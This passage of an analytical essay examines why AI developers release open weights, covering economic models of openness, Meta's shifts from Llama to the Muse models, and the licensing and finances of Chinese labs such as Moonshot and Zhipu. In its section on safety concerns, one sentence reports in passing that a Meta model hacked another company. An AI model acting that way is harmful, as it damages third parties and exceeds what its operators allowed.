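where q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1, O is openness and p is the price of using the model. Writing D for everything except chance, a model's share of builders is

share = e^D ÷ (1 + the sum of e^D over all models)

The 1 stands for builders who choose none of these models. Nobody counts those builders, so Jamison and Yu assume they make up a third of the market.

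The estimates are 11.1 for A, 6.45 for B, −14.92 for G and −0.13 for H. The effect of openness on appeal is therefore 6.45 − 14.92 × q, which falls as model quality (q) rises. For a model of median quality (0.17), scoring half a point higher on one of the six features is associated with 39% higher odds that a builder picks it over nothing. The effect turns negative above a quality of 0.43, and the best model in the sample reaches 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models need such expensive hardware that most builders gain little from being free to download them. The scoring may also explain part of the pattern, because a model loses points if people cannot train it further on modest machines or need extreme hardware to run it. A very large model therefore counts as less open than a small one under the same licence.

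A second equation describes what the developer gets back:

next model's quality = ρ × present quality + θ × number of builders + effect of the next model's size + chance

The estimate of θ is 0.0005, which means that 100 more builders on one model are associated with a score 0.05 higher for the next. That would be a large gain, but the average model in this part of the data had only 24 builders, so the estimated feedback is about 0.01. The estimate uses 62 pairs of successive models and does not control for the date. Models improved quickly in these years while the number of builders grew, so the two could have risen together without one causing the other.

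### A remainder called long-term value

Companies do not publish what openness costs them, so Jamison and Yu infer the cost from behaviour. If a developer chooses its openness optimally, the last bit of openness must cost exactly what it brings in:

κ × O = r × X₁ + v × X₂

The left side is the cost of a little more openness, through imitation and lost sales, and κ sets how steeply that cost rises. X₁ is the number of extra builders that this openness attracts now, and r is what each is worth to the developer. X₂ is X₁ multiplied by the feedback rate θ, a discount for the wait, and the quality of the next model, and v is the value the developer puts on that future quality. The full model adds a cost for models near the frontier, estimated at about zero. Jamison and Yu do not take this estimate literally, because the adoption equation already captures much of the same effect.

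Jamison and Yu estimate the equation in two steps. They first set r at 2.5, ignore the future, and find the κ that brings each model's predicted openness closest to its actual openness, which is about 105. They then keep that κ and estimate r at 0.03 and v at 1,724. On these figures, short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost of openness, and they conclude that long-term value must cover the rest.

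The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that firms choose optimally. The equation requires benefits to equal costs, so any costs that short-term benefits don't cover are attributed to the only other term. But a company may also release weights to recruit researchers, please a government or damage a competitor, or because its managers have misjudged the market. The equation has no constant term to account for motives unrelated to the number of builders. Such motives could matter a good deal, because openness scores vary little between models while the number of builders ranges from 1 to 534 a month.

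The cost figure, κ, is no more reliable. The first step finds κ by assuming that a builder is worth 2.5 today and nothing tomorrow, but the second step then estimates the builder's worth today at about an eightieth of that. When Jamison and Yu start from 5 instead of 2.5, κ, r and v all double. When they start from 1, κ drops to 0.0016. They report that the long-term share stays larger in every case. They also report that they could not estimate all the quantities together, because X₂ is nearly proportional to X₁. Their method recovers the right values from simulated data, which shows that the algebra works when firms behave as the model assumes.

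The estimates also provide very little information about the strongest models, which matter most for safety policy. Above a quality of 0.43, more openness lowers adoption, and with it both the short-term and the long-term benefit. The calibration would then predict no openness at all, and the second step leaves such cases out.

The narrower result is that the immediate gain from attracting builders does not explain how open these companies are. Testing whether long-term value does would require a separate measure of cost, such as the fees a developer lost after a release. Alibaba is a partial exception, since it is the only company for which Jamison and Yu find a clear short-term benefit. That would make sense because Alibaba also sells hosting of its own models.

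### When customers can leave

A release can also help a competitor win customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) focuses on this risk. In its economic model, a developer sells access to its AI model to a customer, such as the maker of a coding tool, that adapts it into a product. In a second period, a rival developer arrives and the customer can switch.

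Openness, written η, covers documentation, tools and licence rights as well as weights. Adapting the model to reach product quality Q costs the customer c × Q² ÷ (1 + η), so openness makes the work cheaper. People use a better product more, and in this model the amount of use equals Q. The customer earns θ per unit of use, pays the developer a fee of w, and therefore chooses

Q = (1 + η) × (θ − w) ÷ 2c

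In the second period, experience with the first developer's model divides the customer's cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is its use in the first period and k is the strength of learning. The cost of switching also falls, by a factor of 1 + η₁, because the customer can reuse published tools and designs with the rival's model. Everything else about the two offers is equal by then, so the customer stays if

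kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The left side is the knowledge a customer would lose by leaving, and the right side is the knowledge it could take along. According to MIT Sloan, switching costs differ greatly among users, so k should vary a lot between customers.

The developer can charge a high or a low fee in the first period, and its best plan is one of three. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but opens the model only as far as it can without losing the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough about it that the developer can be fairly open and still keep the customer. The table applies the formulas of Xu and colleagues to values from one of their examples: θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

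| Strength of learning (k) | Best plan | First fee | First-period openness | Use, first period | Use, second period | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 (rival's model) | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, and the change can be abrupt. At a k of 0.20, choosing Defend over Harvest raises the developer's payoff only from 7.8 to 7.9 but cuts openness by more than three quarters. If real developers face choices this close, a small shift in the market could reverse a release policy, and outsiders would have trouble predicting it.

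### How mandates and subsidies can backfire

If a law requires full openness, a developer that already follows Harvest changes nothing. One that follows Defend has to open up at the same fee, and total welfare (the combined gains of both developers, the customer and the people who use the product) rises. But the law creates a problem if the developer follows Dominate. Its low fee was an investment in keeping the customer, who will leave anyway at full openness, so the developer switches to Harvest and raises its fee.

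In the last row of the table, such a law would raise openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but it would raise the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in the first period would fall from 5.4 to 3.1. The customer would gain 8.4 (in the economic model's units) in the second period, because openness makes the rival's AI model easier to adapt, but this is less than the 13.0 the customer would lose in the first. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

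In this example, the trap appears only for values of k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range that the model covers. It can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model, or if published material is less useful for switching. The result shows that a mandate can do harm through prices, but it is no reason to think that a mandate usually would. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of how lawmakers should define open source when the law rewards it.

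A subsidy for model use can fail in a similar way. Suppose the government pays part of the customer's fee for each unit of use. Customers then use more at any given fee, which makes a high fee more tempting to the developer. In another illustration by Xu and colleagues, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5. For k between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy moves the developer from Dominate to Defend. The customer then pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, rather than 0.8 without it, for a less open model. Use falls in both periods, and welfare falls even before counting the government's spending.

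At lower values of k, the same subsidy can move a developer from Defend to Harvest. Openness then rises, and the two developers, the customer and the users all gain, though their gains may not exceed the cost of the subsidy. This analysis applies to payments tied to model use. Grants of computing power would need a separate analysis.

When the developer and its customer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company opens its model fully, because its own product team can no longer switch to the rival's. Xu and colleagues find that the merger raises welfare when learning is strong but can lower it when learning is weak, because the team has to use a model that may be harder to adapt than the rival's.

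For open weight models, the most doubtful assumption Xu and colleagues make is that a developer can open fully and still charge a fee of 2.5, because nobody else sells access to its model. A developer that has released its weights under a permissive licence faces competing hosts and could not raise its fee in response to a mandate, so the trap would not arise in this form. The developer would instead lose the income, and might train a weaker model next time or none at all. Xu and colleagues exclude that response by holding the quality of both models fixed. Their results fit best where the developer publishes tools and documentation for a model that only it can serve, or where its licence stops others from hosting the model. They acknowledge that their measure of welfare also leaves out safety.

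### Where the predictions differ

Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) comes closest to the older theory of complements. As Jamison and Yu summarize it, the developer of an open model gives it away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or business partnerships. Releasing the model pays when that service is profitable enough and the applications others build increase demand for it.

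All four accounts agree with Lerner and Tirole that a developer with a weak model has some reason to be open. They disagree about how open a developer with an excellent model and loyal customers will be. Habibi expects it to close. Xu and colleagues expect it to charge little and be fairly open, provided its rivals' models are about as good. Leisten's answer depends on what the service earns. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held most of the enterprise market and kept their best models closed, as Habibi would predict. That does not refute Xu and colleagues, whose economic model excludes large differences in capability.

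| Study | Release or openness should increase when | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habibi | The model's lead over open models is small and the developer has a medium share of applications | Developers release models with large leads as often as others |
| Jamison and Yu | Outside builders do more to improve the developer's next model | Widely adopted models have no better successors than similar models that few people adopt |
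| Xu and colleagues | Learning is either very weak or strong | Customers switch as easily after long use of a model as after short use |
| Leisten | The complementary service earns more | Developers stay just as open after their service income collapses |

Habibi's claim about leads is the easiest to check, because test scores and release dates are public. Kimi K3 already looks like a counterexample. Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index in July 2026, in a report that Xu and colleagues cite. Moonshot released the weights even though it has no large software business that would benefit from outside improvements. Habibi also expected that, as open models improved, only companies with many applications would keep training new ones, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all continued to do so.

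The theory might still be defensible if the model included more than one closed developer. Habibi includes only one, whose fees depend on its lead over the open alternative, but Moonshot also competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for paying customers. A developer whose model is well ahead of every open competitor can still earn only modest fees if several closed models are better. The lead over the best closed model may therefore predict release better than the lead over the best open one, and a new regression could include both.

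Release records are much less useful for testing the other accounts. Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 fits a move from Harvest to Defend, but the developer in Leisten's account would also tighten its terms to protect its hosting income. Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability, complementary products and marketing can all produce the patterns they describe. They propose an experiment that would give teams of programmers different amounts of experience with one model, set them new tasks on that model and on a rival's, and compare the costs. Testing Leisten's account requires figures for hosting income, which few developers publish.

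Jamison and Yu's account could be tested by checking whether outside builders' work on one model helps improve the next. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, so Alibaba has plenty of outside work to learn from. If it does learn from that work, new Qwen models should improve most in the areas where outsiders have been most active.

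## Why did Meta release its models, withhold them and release them again?

Meta is a useful test of these theories because it has changed its release policy three times since 2023, while Mark Zuckerberg has remained in charge and advertising on Facebook and Instagram has continued to supply most of its income. The kind of company Meta is therefore cannot fully explain these changes.

### From Llama to Muse

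Meta gave its first large language model, LLaMA, to a limited group of academics in February 2023, and the weights leaked online about a week later. In July it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta's permission. The release won over programmers who had feared that the technology would stay limited to a small group, according to *How A.I. Made Mark Zuckerberg Popular Again in Silicon Valley*.

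The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg called it the first open model at the frontier. Llama 4 went badly. *Life After Llama* describes critics' allegations that benchmark answers had contaminated its training data. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang's division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. In May Wang said the model was unsuitable for open sourcing.

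The dates of the Muse Spark models up to version 1.3 come from the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Researchers, by invitation |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public, with licence restrictions |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Public, with licence restrictions |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public, with licence restrictions |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public, with licence restrictions |
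| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | None |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | None |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | None at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | None |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | None |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public, with licence restrictions |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a single consumer graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the model's "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones.

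### What Meta promised and what it released

News reports of 10 August differed on what Meta would release after Glimmer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Muse Spark 1.2 would go open source, while Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open "a version of" it within weeks. Meta itself committed to less. In a letter that day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon" but named none. Wang promised "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), from the research firm Futurum.

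Meta kept Wang's promise 66 days later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are used to compute each token. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it together. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, but Meta had given it additional safety training. The software vendor Mixpeek also notes that the weights behind Meta's paid service are still closed. The public therefore received a separate version, as Wang's wording had allowed.

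The model's terms are also more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta wrote its own licence, with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Other developers presumably have to pay or negotiate. Seven companies were selling access to the model on the day of its release.

By then Meta had two newer models. It had declined to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It launched the stronger Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open and kept it closed. Wang then said explicitly that Meta would keep releasing good open models but would not open its strongest ones (Sina, 2026, *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型*).

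### The reasons Meta gave

Zuckerberg made his fullest commercial case for releasing models in a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that Meta needed the best technology without being locked into "a competitor's closed ecosystem", a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. His example was Apple, whose rules and fees had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. He argued that a release would do little harm to Meta's business, because the company did not depend on selling access to models and competitors would soon match any one model.

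Zuckerberg also expected to save money. Years earlier, Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres, and it saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardized on them. If outside developers built tools around Llama and chip makers tuned their products to run it, Meta could use those improvements too. Laptop Mag's *Mark Zuckerberg shares an important message about the future of AI* reports that his main historical parallel was Unix, whose closed versions lost ground to Linux.

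A year later, Zuckerberg emphasized safety. He wrote on 30 July 2025 that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, correctly took this as a sign that the policy was changing.

In his letter of August 2026, Zuckerberg argued for openness mainly on political grounds, writing that wide access to AI keeps any one company, government or machine from gaining too much power, and that America should lead in open models. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and earn income by auctioning extra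 computing to those who wanted more. In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), he said that he was publishing the letter then because Meta was close to having much stronger models, and that he saw it partly as a recruiting pitch.

Zuckerberg's commercial case for open release in 2024 rested partly on the argument that giving away a single model gives away little. He undercut that case in his 2026 letter, where he wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. He was writing about competition between companies and countries, not about when to publish weights. But a company that believes this has a good reason to sell its newest model first and release the weights later. Muse Spark Open came out 71 days after Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.2.

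### The reasons outsiders inferred

*Patience* starts with the fees Meta gave up, which were close to nothing for Glimmer because Meta was never going to sell much access to a model of that size. The larger loss is the usage records, which Meta values enough to offer developers a steep discount if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers.

But Patience also sees a benefit for Meta in getting around Apple and Google. A personal assistant that works all day needs access to files, calendars and the screen. On phones, Apple and Google give their own software more of this access than they give Meta's, but Meta's models can get it on a personal computer. This argument resembles Zuckerberg's 2024 complaint about Apple, although the 2026 letter does not make it.

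Patience also points out that Meta pays nothing for tokens that people compute on their own machines. That could matter a lot to a company that wants to give billions of people a free assistant. For now the saving must be small, because those people use the assistant on Meta's servers and hardly any of them will download a model.

Constellation Research thought Meta returned to open releases because it had noticed that AI was becoming more expensive to run and that businesses wanted control over their models. Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* (2026), argued that companies that are behind always call for openness because it erodes the leaders' advantage. The vendor blog Tech Jack Solutions suggested that Meta had earlier closed Muse Spark because it needed income from AI to match its spending. That is plausible, but the financial pressure had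 not eased by August. Meta had just raised the minimum it planned to invest in 2026 to $130 billion, and its free cash flow in the second quarter was 91% lower than a year before.

### Requests to Washington and a role for the board

Zuckerberg's August letter asks the American government to:

- make it easier to build data centres and power plants
- keep export controls on advanced chips
- loosen the restrictions on training data that American developers face
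- protect distillation, including from other companies' models
- leave foreign open models available to Americans
- control dangerous biological and chemical materials more than knowledge about them
- avoid fixed review periods before a model's release

He proposed that, instead of going through fixed reviews, developers give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help it protect important computer systems. Officials would get an early warning but no set time to act, which is a bigger drawback for open models because their release cannot be undone.

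The newsletter Platformer linked several of these requests to Meta's interests. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, looser data rules would help it in lawsuits over the works it trained on, and legal distillation would let it learn from stronger models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest in distillation and have lobbied for help against it. Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on foreign open models is harder to explain as self-interest, because a ban would have removed the strongest competitors to Meta's own open models. But it might also have set a precedent for restricting open weights in general.

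The letter also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Meta had changed its licensing twice in six months, and Patience reads the announcement as reassuring businesses that openness would now depend on a process rather than one executive's preference. But neither power obliges Meta to release anything. The directors can make Meta more cautious, which doesn't help a customer who fears that the next model will be closed.

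Heath calls the arrangement a meaningful check but points out that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him choose who sits on the board. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said that the model had met the thresholds of the company's own safety framework and that a full evaluation report would follow, but it did not say what the directors had done.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

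The table compares five explanations with Meta's main policy changes. "Yes" means that someone relying on that explanation alone would have expected the change.

| Explanation | Opens Llama 2, July 2023 | Closes Muse Spark, April 2026 | Releases Glimmer and promises more, August 2026 | Opens Muse Spark 1.2 but not Wonder, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leadership | No | Yes | No | No |
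| Cheap complements | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Safety concerns | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Politics in Washington | No | No | Yes | No |
| Distance from the frontier | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Meta's shift to closed models followed a change in leadership. Wang arrived in June 2025, Zuckerberg's cautious letter followed within weeks, and the first model from Wang's division was closed. But Wang also announced the return to open weights. The reorganization may explain part of the gap between open releases, since Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could resume them now that the new division was "up and running". By then, however, the division had launched Muse Spark and two updates, all closed.

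**Cheap complements.** Meta earns more from advertising when good AI is cheap, and that was as true in April 2026 as in 2023. The theory can explain the closure only if the fees Meta could earn by keeping its models closed had grown. They probably had, since Meta was spending far more on AI and was preparing to sell access to its models. The theory is better at explaining which models Meta opened in 2026 than when. Meta released Glimmer, which could earn almost nothing in fees, under a permissive licence, and Muse Spark 1.2, which could earn more, under a restrictive one. It kept Wonder, which could earn the most, closed.

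Safety concerns could explain the 2025 letter, the decision to keep Muse Spark closed and the extra training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open. In a September post, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had delayed shipping Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Safety concerns explain Meta's actions in August much less well. Meta promised then to open a successor to the model that Wang had called unsuitable in May, and it made the promise days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Fortune, 2026). A company that sincerely judged releases by their marginal risk could still have made this decision, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. A somewhat weaker American model therefore added less to what people could already do than it would have in April.

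Politics in Washington is a better explanation for Meta's August 2026 release than for its earlier decisions. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter appeared while lawmakers in California and Washington were considering bills that, according to Time, would have limited what companies like Meta could release. But Meta had been publishing weights for a year by then, so the bills cannot have started the policy. Politics did not favour withholding models either, since the White House had published a plan that encouraged American open models a week before Zuckerberg's cautious letter of July 2025. In August 2026, Meta published its requests to the government on the same day as Glimmer, a few weeks after an industry letter in support of open weights, and a company that asks the government not to restrict open models is more persuasive if it has just released one.

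Meta had probably decided to release open models again before it launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model. Axios had reported in April that Meta would return to open models. Zuckerberg told Heath that he had spent a month or two on the letter and had written the long version before his *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered on 28 July. Meta also needed time to train Glimmer. Patience, however, thought Meta was reacting to something, because it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 five days after the closed launch.

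**Distance from the frontier** is the explanation that fits best. Meta was behind when it opened Llama 2. It had largely caught up when it closed Muse Spark. In Meta's own tests, the model scored 42.8% on a hard set of health questions, against 40.1% for the next best, and narrowly led on a test of web research. Chinese developers then released stronger open models, which reduced what Meta could charge for a model of that class. In the title of its October announcement, Meta claims only the best *American* open weight model. That same week, it withheld Wonder, which customers could not replace with a free model.

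The biggest failed prediction is for Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta released in July 2024 even though the model was close to the best closed ones and ahead of other open models. This fits the exception that Habibi found for large technology companies. Meta did not yet have a serious business selling access to its models, so a lead would have earned it little in fees. By 2026 it could earn fees from a lead, because it was charging developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

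## Why do Chinese developers release some of their strongest models?

Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue whether or not it releases them. Most Chinese companies that publish strong models have no comparable income. Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) are young companies whose main product is their models. Alibaba is the exception because it has large online shopping and cloud computing businesses.

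Commentators have suggested six main motives for Chinese developers to release some of their strongest models. The developers may want to reach foreign customers who will not send data to China, use other companies' computers because they lack chips of their own, impress investors, sell cloud computing, share research costs with rivals, or please the state. Each motive fits some companies much better than others.

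### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3

Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but the model drew so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope*. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had said in a March 2024 interview that opening a leading model would "very likely be irrational" and that laggards were the ones who might do it (quoted in Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*).

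After Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, it quickly had more customers than it could easily serve, and some businesses offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in return for priority (CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026)).

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 17 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, it stopped taking new users on 19 July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on schedule. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build K3, which the company denies.

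K2's licence had asked large users only for credit. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) notes. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model's download page, keeps that rule and adds one for hosts. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if both of these are true:

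- The company or an affiliate sells access to language models in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
- The company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

The second condition counts all revenue, so a large cloud company with a small AI business would still have to sign an agreement. Internal use is free for companies of any size, and a company can also build K3 into specific features of its own product without an agreement. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

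The licence does not state a price. In August Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 (China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026)). The companies had not yet agreed on how to split the revenue, who could see customer data or how to audit token counts, according to 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026). Large businesses often buy K3 as part of a cloud contract worth tens of millions of dollars, with discounts on the whole package, so someone has to decide how much of the bill to attribute to K3 (钛媒体's *免费的代价*). Several smaller hosts had already accepted similar terms, and Amazon was offering K3 by early October.

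A revenue share also raises the lowest price at which hosts can afford to sell. If computing costs c per token and the host owes Moonshot a share s of its sales, it breaks even at

p = c ÷ (1 − s)

If Moonshot takes a 30% share, that price is 43% above the cost of computing, and Moonshot receives the difference. Prices for K3 are unusually similar across providers. Moonshot, Together and Modal all charge about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and DigitalOcean charges slightly less. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* notes that these hosts have different costs and could set their own prices, but found no evidence that Moonshot sets prices for them.

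### How hosts earn money from models they did not train

Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash had no such clause. Zhipu published it on 26 August 2026 under the permissive MIT licence and offered access on OpenRouter at half its usual price. Other hosts were selling the same model within hours. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports tracking by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that Zhipu had 12 competitors after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Use of the model grew by 17% over those weeks, but Zhipu's share of the tokens fell from 88% to 22%, so it was serving 70% fewer tokens than at the start.

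The cloud providers that host Chinese models have no training costs to recover, and they usually pay the developers no licence fee, according to a September report by the research firm Rhodium, summarized in 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what OpenRouter's customers spend on its models (ИноСМИ's *Дар всему человечеству* (2026), a translation of an article in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*).

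Demand for hosting platforms is also growing in the United States. Of the businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, 6.1% paid a hosting platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026).

The sales a developer keeps are also less profitable. Zhipu's gross margin on sales of model access, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was 18.9% in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Epoch estimates that Anthropic earns a margin of 85% on its closed model Opus 4.8. Competition from hosts is probably not the whole reason for the difference, because Epoch puts the margin at 70% to 80% for DeepSeek, which has sharply cut the cost of running its models.

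### What the accounts show

Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong and have to publish their accounts. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 825 million yuan from its platform and sales of model access. That was 86.5% of its revenue, which implies a total of about 950 million yuan, or $135 million. At a margin of 24.6%, those sales left about $29 million for other expenses. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training one frontier open weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, about seven times that amount. Investors make up the difference, and Zhipu has raised more than 30 billion yuan from its stock market listing and a later share sale.

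Over the same six months, MiniMax had about $18 left from every $100 of sales after running its models (a gross margin of 17.9%), and it spent $250 on research and development. It therefore lost about $232 per $100 of sales before marketing and administration.

Open weights are only part of the reason MiniMax has struggled to pay for training. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of the people who used its video, audio and companion apps paid for them, and the apps had a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for its business platform. A Chinese developer that kept its weights private and relied on consumers would also have struggled.

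Revenue has been rising quickly. Zhipu's sales of model access reached an annual rate of $1.6 billion at the end of August, up from $1 billion in early July. Such rates multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve, so they far exceed the money a company has received. Even by this measure, the six leading Chinese developers together earned about a tenth as much from AI in September as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

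### Foreign customers and scarce chips

Many foreign companies will not send confidential data to a service run from China. With published weights, they can run a Chinese model on their own computers or pay an American host such as Together, which runs Kimi models in American data centres. Reaching these customers matters a great deal to MiniMax, which gets about 60% of its revenue from abroad. In September HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. MiniMax built it by training its open M3 model on more than a trillion further tokens of Arabic text.

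The GLM-5.3-Flash figures offer some support for this motive. Only eight of Zhipu's 26 competitors charged less than it did, so the other 18 must have won any business they got for reasons other than price. Those reasons could include the location of the data, but also speed or an existing contract. There is therefore good evidence that customers care where a model runs, but only indirect evidence that this is why developers publish weights. A developer could also address that concern by licensing a closed model to an American cloud company.

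Chip shortages are the most disputed of the six motives. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power, which makes releasing weights more attractive. Chan says that publishing weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have paid for.

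Kotasthane and colleagues call it a myth that a shortage of chips drives Chinese companies to release their models. They distinguish between training a model, which takes a fixed stock of chips for weeks or months, and serving it, which takes more chips with every new user. They accept that Chinese companies have trouble matching American ones at serving, but they cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies and argue that older chips can handle ordinary requests. Their main objection is that if shortage were the driver, companies with few chips would open their models and companies with many would keep them closed. Yet Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud, releases the most models, and several startups with few chips began by charging for access.

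This is a good argument against shortage as an explanation for the whole industry, but it is less convincing for Moonshot. Alibaba has a separate reason to release its models, and a cloud company's idle chips do not help a startup that cannot afford them or cannot fit a model the size of K3 on them.

Timing is a bigger problem for the shortage explanation. Moonshot promised K3's weights before the rush of new subscribers, so the shortage that followed cannot have caused the release, although Moonshot had reason to expect another shortage after the one in the spring. A shortage also explains only why a developer would want other companies to host its model. Moonshot could have contracted with a few hosts and kept the weights private. Publishing the weights spares a developer from negotiating with hosts, but K3's licence makes most of those negotiations necessary anyway.

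A capacity shortage makes it cheaper for a developer to release its weights. A developer that is already turning customers away loses few fees when they go to another host, because it could not have served many of them anyway. Under a revenue-sharing licence, it can even earn something from them. Shortage is therefore a credible supporting reason for Moonshot to release its weights, but it does not fully explain the decision.

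### Attention and capital

Moonshot's fundraising closely followed K3's success. Two days after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, reported that the company was preparing to go public. A funding round at the end of July valued it at $35 billion, and by September investors were discussing a $50 billion valuation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, links the company's plan for a second listing in Shanghai partly to its need for cash.

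Investors in these companies are paying mainly for future revenue. In Rhodium's comparison, DeepSeek was valued at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Widespread use is one of the few signs a company with so little revenue can offer that its revenue will grow, and releasing weights for free spreads a model quickly.

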